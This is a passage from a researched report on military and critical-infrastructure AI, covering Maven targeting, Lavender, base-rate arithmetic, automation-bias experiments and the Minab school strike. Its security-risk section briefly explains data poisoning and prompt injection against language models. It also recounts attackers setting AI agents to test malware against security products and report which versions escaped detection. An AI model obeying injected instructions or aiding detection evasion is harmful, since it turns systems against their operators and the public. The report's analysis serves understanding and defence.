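# Military and critical-infrastructure uses of AI today and their security risks

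## What AI does in armed forces and essential services

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, draft plans, run simulations and manage supplies. Operators of power, water and transport systems use it to forecast demand, watch for faults and sometimes control equipment. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, defines AI as the ability of machines to do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. The definition appears in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

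A definition this wide covers both chatbots and missile sensors, and counts of military AI depend on who is counting. The department had reported 378 uses by February 2026, according to GAO. Tom's Hardware, in *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, cites a Congressional Research Service count of more than 685 AI-related projects tied to weapons systems.

### The kinds of AI in use

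Image recognition is the oldest and most widespread kind of AI in combat. The software learns from labelled pictures and then marks similar objects in new ones. *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны* ("How artificial intelligence is changing the rules of war"), in the Russian magazine Эксперт, splits the job into detection (finding where an object is), recognition (identifying what it looks like) and tracking (following where it goes). Recognition measures resemblance to past examples, so the software can label a farm vehicle as a rocket launcher if the two look enough alike. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted platform for combining data and selecting targets, grew out of a 2017 project to scan drone video. A civilian example is face matching at airports, which GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) lists among federal uses.

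Data fusion combines reports from many sources into one picture. *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military uses the Maven system to drive its AI transition"), published by the Chinese military's news site 中国军网, describes how the software aligns reports in time and place, removes duplicates and resolves contradictions. If it fails to remove duplicates, one truck seen by a radar, a satellite and a drone appears as three trucks on the map. In *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026), an officer of the 4th Infantry Division says that the US Army's Next-Generation Command and Control puts incoming reports into a shared data layer that every level of a division can read. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a similar civilian use, in which network defenders scan their systems with tools that take account of newly discovered software flaws and current network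 activity.

Forecasting estimates what will happen next, and optimisation searches the available actions for the one that scores best against a stated goal. Air defence needs both. Эксперт reports that Chinese researchers published a neural network in 2022 that predicts the path of a hypersonic missile after launch, and that the British navy in 2021 tested Sycoiea, a program that assesses threats and helps choose countermeasures. A power company also uses both when it predicts tomorrow's demand and works out the cheapest set of plants to meet it. Optimisation doesn't account for anything the goal leaves out, so if the goal doesn't include keeping a reserve for a cold night, the cheapest plan will have no reserve.

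Large language models (AI models trained on text) answer questions, draft documents and write code. In early 2026, the US Marine Corps made GenAI.mil, a language-model service, its official chatbot for routine drafting, analysis and logistics work. Civilian security teams use language models to look for flaws in source code. These models write fluently even when they are wrong, so readers cannot judge an answer's accuracy by how well it reads.

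An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so it can carry out a series of actions by itself. The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents for battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with headquarters, according to *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (Report, 2026), an Azerbaijani news agency's summary of ten projects that GAO examined. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a more aggressive use, generating target options for commanders. On the civilian side, a water company could let an agent read its maintenance records, order a replacement pump and book the crew. An agent may act on a mistake before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot only displays its output for someone to read.

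Real platforms mix these kinds of AI. Maven combines image recognition and data fusion with a program that proposes a weapon for each target. Palantir, which builds Maven, has added Anthropic's Claude language models. If the image recognition misreads a photograph, several later stages can therefore use the error as if it were fact.

### Who decides, and what the computer controls

An AI decision-support system sorts data or recommends actions, but a person formally makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A system counts as decision support whether an officer studies its recommendation for an hour or approves it in ten seconds.

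A single weapon can also combine human control and autonomy. Some Ukrainian drones can lock on to a target in the camera image and keep steering towards it after jamming has cut the link to the operator. Nobody can then call the drone back, but it falls short of the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person chose the target. The magazine Эксперт likewise distinguishes the authority to fly a drone to an object from the authority to decide what to attack. It adds that the more drones one operator handles, the more often the operator has to leave the decision to the software on board.

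Official terms are a poor guide to what AI does in armed forces. In December 2026, Major General Christopher Norrie, acting commander of US Army Europe and Africa, spoke of "autonomous kill webs". In these, satellites detect a target, ground robots and tethered drones locate it, and strike drones destroy it, all through one control station. *US Army Building "Autonomous Kill Webs" On Russia's Doorstep* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes the speech at length, but it is unclear from the quoted passages whether a person at that station approves each strike. No treaty yet governs such weapons, so any requirement for human approval depends on national rules.

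Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger the public or the economy, such as power, water, transport and communications. Its operators use two kinds of computer systems. Office computers hold email, bills and maintenance records. Operational technology monitors and controls physical equipment, often through programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers that operate pumps, valves and switches. An error in operational technology can therefore have physical effects, such as opening a valve, rather than just producing a wrong document.

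The separation between office computers and the control room is weaker than it sounds, because operators act on advice from office software. If a forecasting program on an office computer underestimates demand and the control room follows the forecast, too few generators will be running the next morning, even though the program doesn't control them.

### How much money, and in which countries

The US defence budget for fiscal year 2026 had a dedicated line for AI and autonomy for the first time, worth $13.4 billion. Most of this was for vehicles, with $9.4 billion for drones and $1.7 billion for autonomous vessels. Another $1.2 billion was for supporting AI software, as Tom's Hardware reports from an analysis of the budget request.

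The request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, is far larger. The main items stand in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book*:

| Item requested | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Government-owned computing infrastructure for AI | 46.0 |
| Fitting AI into platforms, systems and workflows | 6.8 |
| Maven and the Joint Fires Network | 2.3 |
| AI research and development | 2.2 |
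| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 |

Remotely operated systems may contain very little AI, so even this table overstates spending on AI. Other official totals group the spending differently. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026), a set of briefing slides, lists $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Those sums include defences against enemy drones and overlap with the table, so adding them to it would count some money twice. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) allots only $4.5 billion of the $53.6 billion to the software and interfaces that let machines work together.

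Congress has not approved most of this funding. About $85 billion of the roughly $111 billion in the table depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill by simple majority. The administration wants $350 billion for defence through reconciliation. The House has passed a budget resolution with $60 billion, largely for munitions and the costs of current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). In mid-October the government was still running on stopgap funding, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026).

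The Defense Autonomous Working Group, which tests drones with US commandos, had $225.9 million in 2026. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the group, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would give it an additional $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That would still be a large increase, but a small fraction of the Pentagon's request.

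Elsewhere the evidence comes in fragments:

- Israel is adopting decision-support systems, as are Russia and China, for work that ranges from logistics to cyber operations, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*.
- Ukraine flies the drones described above, and in 2022 its forces received target coordinates through Maven.
- Russia strikes about 300 targets a day in Ukraine with unmanned systems and feeds the data to AI platforms, according to an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Tom's Hardware cites.
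- China's army has asked suppliers for decision-support systems, AI to counter US naval forces and AI to manipulate information, as Georgetown University researchers found in thousands of procurement requests.
- NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025.

Some of these facts are stronger evidence than others. A procurement request shows what an army wants, but not whether the product arrived or worked. The Russian figure counts strikes by unmanned systems, many of which may not have involved AI. Armed forces also do not need a large budget to use AI. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

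Much of the rest is secret. The Pentagon wants $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" and gives details only to people with a higher security clearance. The Pentagon's research office estimates that it knows of roughly 70 to 80 percent of what the armed services are developing in AI and similar fields, according to another GAO study reported by The Washington Times (2026).

Suppliers and users fill part of the information gap, but they have an interest in promoting these systems. The claim that Maven draws on more than 150 data sources comes from Palantir's public demonstrations. Osborn writes that the Army has cut the time between spotting a target and firing from minutes to "milliseconds", but a few lines later he puts it at seconds, which is a thousand times longer. The officer he quotes gives no figure. Government buyers are not always able to assess such claims either. Officials at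 civilian agencies told GAO that they had trouble finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals.

### Four kinds of security risk

The simplest risk is that an AI system makes a mistake without anyone tampering with it. It may face conditions unlike those it was trained on, or draw a false conclusion from two true reports. For example, Homeland Security News Wire reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to intercepted signals and public data led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The usual remedy is more testing on harder cases.

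Testing does little to reduce the second risk, automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust the system too much. The ship case is also an example, since a wrong lead can nearly cause a boarding only if people act on it. The volume of output makes the problem worse. According to 中国军网, Maven can overload commanders with information in intense fighting and weaken their decisions. The site belongs to a rival military and cites no test, but the concern is reasonable and American critics share it.

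An enemy may also tamper with the system. Data poisoning corrupts the data an AI system learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. Prompt injection hides instructions in a document or web page that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. Cruder methods also work, such as planting a forged shipping record or a fake photograph where the software will collect it. Armed forces mix their own intelligence with commercial and public data because more data usually makes the system more useful, but this increases their exposure to tampering.

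Finally, attackers can use AI against targets that use none, such as a water company that has never bought an AI product. In February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack, and broke into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. Basic password security would have stopped much of the damage. In another case, from June, attackers set several agents to test malicious code against different security products and report which versions escaped detection. GAO took both cases from industry reporting.

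### Four questions for judging any use

The consequences of an AI system's output vary widely. A spare-parts forecast determines what a warehouse stocks, while a target recommendation may determine who dies. What the system leaves out also matters, because when software passes one image in a hundred to an analyst, no one will look at the other ninety-nine.

People who check AI targeting need enough time and a separate source of information. Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who commands the US Army's long-range fires headquarters in Europe, says it must handle 1,500 targets a day, DeCamp reports. That is one every 58 seconds, day and night. Reviewers working in parallel could spend longer on each target, but Carpenter said no conference centre could hold enough analysts for the job. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers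 the corresponding complaint from critics at a Washington hearing in September. More time doesn't help without separate information, because a reviewer who sees only the system's own screen can confirm little except that the screen is consistent with itself.

The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials concede projects do not always follow the department's own guidelines closely.

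AI errors are easier to detect in some uses than in others. A power company learns by the next evening how far its demand forecast was off, but a military that bombs the wrong building may have nobody on the ground to find out. A launcher that the software misses won't appear in the records until it fires. When errors are this hard to detect, a system may have a good track record only because nobody has checked for them.

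AI uses differ in how far their results can be undone. A clerk can cancel an order for parts. An operator can restart a pump, but by then some homes will have lost water. Nobody can reverse a strike, so any useful check has to come before it, when commanders most want to save time.

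## Finding and selecting targets

Armies chose targets through a fixed series of steps long before they had AI. Staff collect sensor data, detect objects in it, match those objects with other intelligence, nominate some as targets, pair each target with a weapon, get a commander's approval, strike, and assess the damage. The US military now uses the Maven platform at every step. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) describes Maven in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, drawing on public demonstrations, published interviews and unpublished Palantir documents.

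### The eight steps

When a drone films a truck-mounted missile launcher parked at the edge of a village, the video enters Maven along with everything else the headquarters collects. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into the platform, and people in industry told CSIS the number has since grown. Maven combines the sources on one map, while people decide where drones fly and what satellites photograph. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project at the start, says analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The map still has gaps. An area may look empty because no enemy is there or because no drone has flown over it.

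Image-recognition software then detects the launcher and draws a yellow box around it. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places the military must not strike, such as schools and hospitals, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Recognition software typically gives each object a score and draws a box only if the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the software finds more launchers but also mistakes more farm trucks for launchers. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.

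The analyst looks for a second sign of the launcher in other intelligence, such as a radar signal or an intercepted radio call. Maven shows these signs together, but the analyst has to judge whether they come from the same vehicle and are still current. Old records are a particular danger. When an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, US intelligence maps did not show that the building had become a school, according to a preliminary military assessment described in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

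Staff next decide which objects to nominate as targets. They filter out those they may not lawfully attack and rank the rest by priority, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. Klare reports that since Palantir added Claude to Maven in late 2024, commanders can request lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. The ranking covers only the kind of target requested, so a launcher may come first on a list of missile batteries and still matter little to the campaign.

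For each target, a program proposes aircraft or artillery, with suitable munitions. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, and picks one. The fastest option isn't always the best, since the nearest aircraft may carry a bomb large enough to destroy the houses next to the target.

Maven then passes the request up the chain of command, and a commander approves or refuses it. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, describes an army targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each object.

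Software can also carry out much of a strike. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Special Report* that a Palantir representative told the defence publisher Janes about a case in which the company's platform sent a message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot would only have had to confirm by releasing the missile. Palantir's head of UK defence work said in the same report that armed forces can automate targeting as much as they want within the law. Both accounts come from the supplier, but they show how few human actions the design requires after approval.

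After a strike, drones and satellites film the damage, and Maven stores the assessments, which it can use to produce a new target list within minutes. A person still has to establish what the missile hit, because the burnt-out wreck of a farm truck mistaken for a launcher may look like a success on the drone video.

In an interview, Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson says that people had taken part in this cycle at six points. During her reporting in 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing them at three of these points with Maven, and a person was becoming a supervisor at one. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

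### From drone video to 100,000 users

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones filmed far more video than analysts could watch. Officials said publicly that the project had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson concludes from her interviews that it was intended for targeting. Google supplied the first technology. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter in 2018, Newsmax reports, and the company did not renew its contract. Palantir then built the platform that became the Maven Smart System.

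Early versions of Maven worked badly. The team took its first algorithms to a US base in Somalia, where the software processed each video frame separately. The boxes marking objects flickered because the software would detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next. It also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The project then sent someone who knew their work to sit with them and adjust the display. One choice was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which could hide whatever he was carrying on his shoulder. The algorithm eventually found someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed, which won over some sceptics. Manson says Maven remained unreliable for years afterwards.

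The 18th Airborne Corps' first test of the platform, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). The corps then worked with developers in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise in which soldiers used the latest version. By 2022, about 20 people in the corps could do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003.

This comparison is the best-known evidence for Maven. It comes from exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets, and it measures staff numbers and performance against an earlier targeting cell, so it doesn't establish how well 20 people can tell soldiers from civilians in a war.

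The US used Maven during the 2021 Kabul airlift and to help Ukraine in 2022. By early 2024 it had also used Maven to find rocket launchers in Yemen, ships in the Red Sea and possible targets in Iraq and Syria. A five-year contract in May 2024 extended Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract was worth $480 million. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

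Maven's growth accelerated during the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. A Pentagon official told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all units, including the reserves. The Corps's previous licence covered only selected units on a secret network (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

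Many of these users never choose a target. Marines, for example, file routine situation reports through a Maven application. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the platform now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This saves staff from copying data between screens, but it also removes some chances to notice an error, because a person moving a detection between systems has to look at it.

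### What the speed claims measure

Three figures circulate for Maven's speed, and they count different things:

| Claim | What it counts | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | An Army goal |
| 1,000 a day, or 5,000 with language models | Targets that the platform can process | Manson's reporting |
| Over 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets that US forces struck in Iran | A military count |

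The hourly figure is the least well supported. Tom's Hardware reports secondhand that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. But Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that he said in May 2025 that Army leaders were "trying to" use Maven to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Probasco likewise described the number as a hope in 2024, and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* called it the "ultimate goal". The later version probably presents this goal as something Maven can already do.

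Software may well be able to draw boxes around 1,000 possible targets in an hour, but people have to decide what to do about them. If a cell of 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, with no breaks or second opinions.

Manson's daily figures describe capacity. CSIS traces the figure of a fivefold gain from language models to an unnamed official in her book, who said it came on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Neither account includes a test. It is also unclear what "processing" a target involves. It could mean adding an entry to a list, which takes much less work than preparing a target for a commander's approval.

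The Iran figure counts completed strikes, and the pace soon fell. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day but only a little over 2,000 in the first four days, according to Pentagon figures cited by Terrill. After three weeks the rate had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS count reported by Newsmax. The total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages 342 a day, about a fifteenth of the 5,000 that Maven can supposedly process.

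Something other than software therefore limited the strikes, most likely the supply of aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets. Planners can also prepare the targets for a war's first day long in advance. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but it doesn't separate the software's effect from that of the forces involved. Manson says the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". To measure Maven's contribution, a military would have to compare similar operations with and without it.

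Computing power is another limit. Whitworth said in 2024 that Maven was running more models and producing more detections on the same computing power as in 2017, and that it was starting to slow down, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’* (2024). Pentagon officials still named secure computing as one of their biggest problems in September 2026. A slow system is a safety problem because a launcher may have driven away by the time the system marks it.

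### How accurate the image recognition has been

Maven's first combat trial used video from small reconnaissance drones in the Middle East in December 2017. Within a week, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In later tests, which Bloomberg reported in February 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps.

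A commander can't use these older results to judge how Maven performs in 2026. They also don't show that it got worse between 2017 and 2024, because the tests may have used different sensors and harder objects. A single accuracy figure also doesn't measure how often the software marks a harmless object, which matters most to the people nearby.

Accuracy also varies with the surroundings. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* notes that Maven's training pictures came largely from deserts and that its success rate fell elsewhere. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps saw performance drop when the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Manson found that spray on a camera lens sometimes stopped Maven's algorithms from tracking a ship. A gradual decline is hard to spot during operations because the software produces fewer or worse boxes without an error message. Units can catch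 it by regularly testing the software on recent local images that people have labelled.

More recent official figures are mostly about speed. Whitworth said in 2025 that one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes during an exercise. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, said in March 2026 that AI tools can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. Neither statement includes how many of the targets were genuine. A useful test would measure detections and false alarms separately for each type of object, terrain and weather.

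### Why most flags can be wrong

Even when software is accurate, most of the flags it produces can be wrong if the base rate, the share of real targets among everything it examines, is low.

Suppose that software examines 100,000 objects and that 1 percent of them, or 1,000, are military. It detects 90 percent of the military objects, which gives 900 correct flags and leaves 100 targets unnoticed. It also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the 99,000 civilian objects, which gives 4,950 false flags. Of the 5,850 flags in total, only 900 are right, or about 15 percent. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*:

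share of flags that are right = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The same software's flags are right much more often where targets are common. If 10 percent of the objects are military, as might happen near an armoured column in open country, two-thirds of the flags are right. A unit that tests its software there and then moves to a city will find that far more of its flags are wrong, even if the software recognises objects just as well.

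A second source can help a great deal. Suppose that it also detects 90 percent of military objects and raises false alarms on 5 percent of civilian ones. The results depend on how staff combine the two sources, and on whether their errors are independent:

| Rule for flagging an object | Correct flags | Missed targets | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source flags it | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
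| Either of two independent sources flags it | 990 | 10 | 9,653 | 9% |
| Two independent sources both flag it | 810 | 190 | 248 | 77% |
| Both flag it, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 810 | 190 | 2,475 | 25% |

Two sources are independent if an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. An intercepted call from a missile crew is fairly independent of a drone photograph. A second photograph from the same angle is not, because a farm truck that looks like a launcher in the first will probably look like one in the second. Two databases that copied the same old map count as only one source, even if they appear as separate icons on the screen.

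Requiring two sources raises the number of missed targets from 100 to 190, and a launcher crew that stays off the radio may never produce a second trace. But it also gives analysts less to review. At one minute per flag, the 5,850 flags from one source take almost 98 hours, while the 1,058 on which both independent sources agree take less than 18. Commanders can use the time saved to examine each remaining target more closely or to approve more strikes, but only closer examination makes mistakes less likely.

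### Scoring people instead of recognising objects

An analyst can often check a detected launcher by looking at the picture, but a picture doesn't show whether a person belongs to an armed group. Software that looks for members has to infer membership from behaviour, such as phone use, contacts and movements, by comparing each person with people whom the military already counts as members. An innocent person with similar habits may therefore get a high score.

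The best-known example is Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine. They said the system scored residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found about 90 percent of the marks correct. Officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

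If the error rate in the sample held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and military orders. In both accounts, Lavender combines information about individuals, but they disagree over whether officers treated the result as a lead to investigate or a decision to carry out. Records of how long each approval took and which sources it relied on would be much better evidence than what the software is called.

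Lavender's reported 90 percent is the share of its marks that were correct, so it corresponds to the 15 percent in the worked example, not the 90 percent detection rate. The figure also depends on how "militant" is defined. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used the same broad definition, they would have counted marks on such employees as correct.

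Gospel, a related Israeli system, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. A building is easy to find on a satellite image, but whether it is a lawful target depends on who uses it and for what. Recommending buildings is therefore difficult for some of the same reasons as scoring people. An analyst needs recent evidence of what happens inside and who else lives there.

### Ukraine's shared map

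Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Ukraine's Delta with Maven, Gospel and Lavender because all four gather intelligence from many sources to support military decisions. Delta relies more on people in the field than the others do. It is a digital map that soldiers can open in a web browser on a laptop, tablet or phone. Drone crews and reconnaissance units mark enemy positions on it, and other units can see and act on these marks. Ukraine has also added software that detects vehicles in drone video.

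A map of this kind can work without a central computer to spot every target, but people have to keep it current. A mark may stay on the map after the tank it shows has driven away, or two crews may report the same tank separately. Before firing, a unit can catch both errors by sending its own drone to look.

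## Checking a target before a strike

Human review means a person checks an AI output before anyone acts on it. In targeting, it is often the last chance to notice that a supposed launcher is a farm truck or that a former barracks is now a school. Clicking "approve" counts as human review even if the person had no way to spot a mistake, so a rule requiring a human decision doesn't guarantee a real check.

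### What a sound check needs

Whoever reviews the missile launcher at the edge of the village needs current evidence, so they must know when a sensor collected each image or signal. The file may have last been saved years later.

The reviewer also needs an independent source, such as a radio intercept, and should ideally examine it before seeing the software's label, because seeing a vehicle labeled "launcher" makes it harder to recognize that it is a farm truck.

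A reviewer with doubts about a target needs the authority to stop the strike, or a direct line to the officer who has it. If commanders treat every refusal as a delay, reviewers will soon start approving doubtful cases, even if they have the formal authority to refuse.

The record should show who approved the target, which evidence they opened, how old that evidence was and how long the review took. Commanders can then notice that checks are failing before a mistaken strike kills anyone. Warning signs include approvals within seconds and a reviewer who never rejects a target. A more direct test is to slip known civilian objects into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

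### What the law of war requires

The law of war makes the people who plan and decide on an attack responsible for checking the target, whatever software they use. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If they doubt whether a school or house is being used for military purposes, they must presume that it isn't.

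The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It nevertheless accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and since 2023 the Pentagon has instructed commanders in its manual to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. A crew under fire can check less than a headquarters that is preparing a list of fixed buildings. AI can make more checks feasible, for example by comparing every building on a list with the latest satellite image. Lack of time during a fast campaign is a weak excuse for not checking if the attacking side chose when to attack and how fast to strike.

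### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias, or trusting a machine more than its accuracy justifies, can lead people to act on wrong advice or miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement.

People can die when a crew relies on a faulty automated identification or acts against a correct one. In 2003, faulty automated identification by US Patriot air-defence systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' established practice was to leave the automatic settings on. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

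An earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

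People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with some background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

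In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it, the cadets followed the AI to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0 percent of the time.

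These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, it misled the cadets 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent of the time, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion the larger problem. But judging by the number of rounds, this figure appears to include people who had already answered correctly and so had nothing to change.

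The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they were told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be right in the experiment, so the cadets were trusting a label. Even careful reviewers could similarly trust a system in a city because it did well in desert tests.

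The results are encouraging about training, but they don't show how officers perform in a war. The cadets were volunteers, spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey and faced no consequences for errors. They also recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box first. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook objects that the software missed. Long experience with an accurate system may make reviewers less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

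### How much time each target gets

Suppose that a headquarters keeps 20 reviewers on duty day and night. This staffing is illustrative, since the US military has not said how many people review targets. Together the reviewers have 28,800 minutes a day, which they can divide among the targets:

| Targets per day | Minutes per target with one reviewer | Minutes each if two people review every target |
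|---|---|---|
| 342, the average number struck in the Iran war | 84.2 | 42.1 |
| 1,000 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| 1,500, the rate US Army planners in Europe expect | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| 5,000, Maven's reported capacity with language models | 5.8 | 2.9 |

Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes at least 60 people working eight-hour shifts, not counting days off. The table also leaves out meetings, handovers and waiting for a drone to arrive.

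Reviewers can spend more time on some targets than on others. At 1,000 targets a day, they could spend ten minutes on each of 900 simple cases, such as missile launchers in open desert, and more than three hours on each of the other 100, which might be buildings in towns. At 5,000 targets a day, ten minutes for each of 4,500 simple cases would take 45,000 minutes, far more than the reviewers have.

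This approach fails if the sorting is wrong. A school can look like a simple case that doesn't need three hours of review if an old entry in the military's database has listed it for years as an enemy base.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most detailed account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

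The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. By 2017, it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site but stored a note about them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

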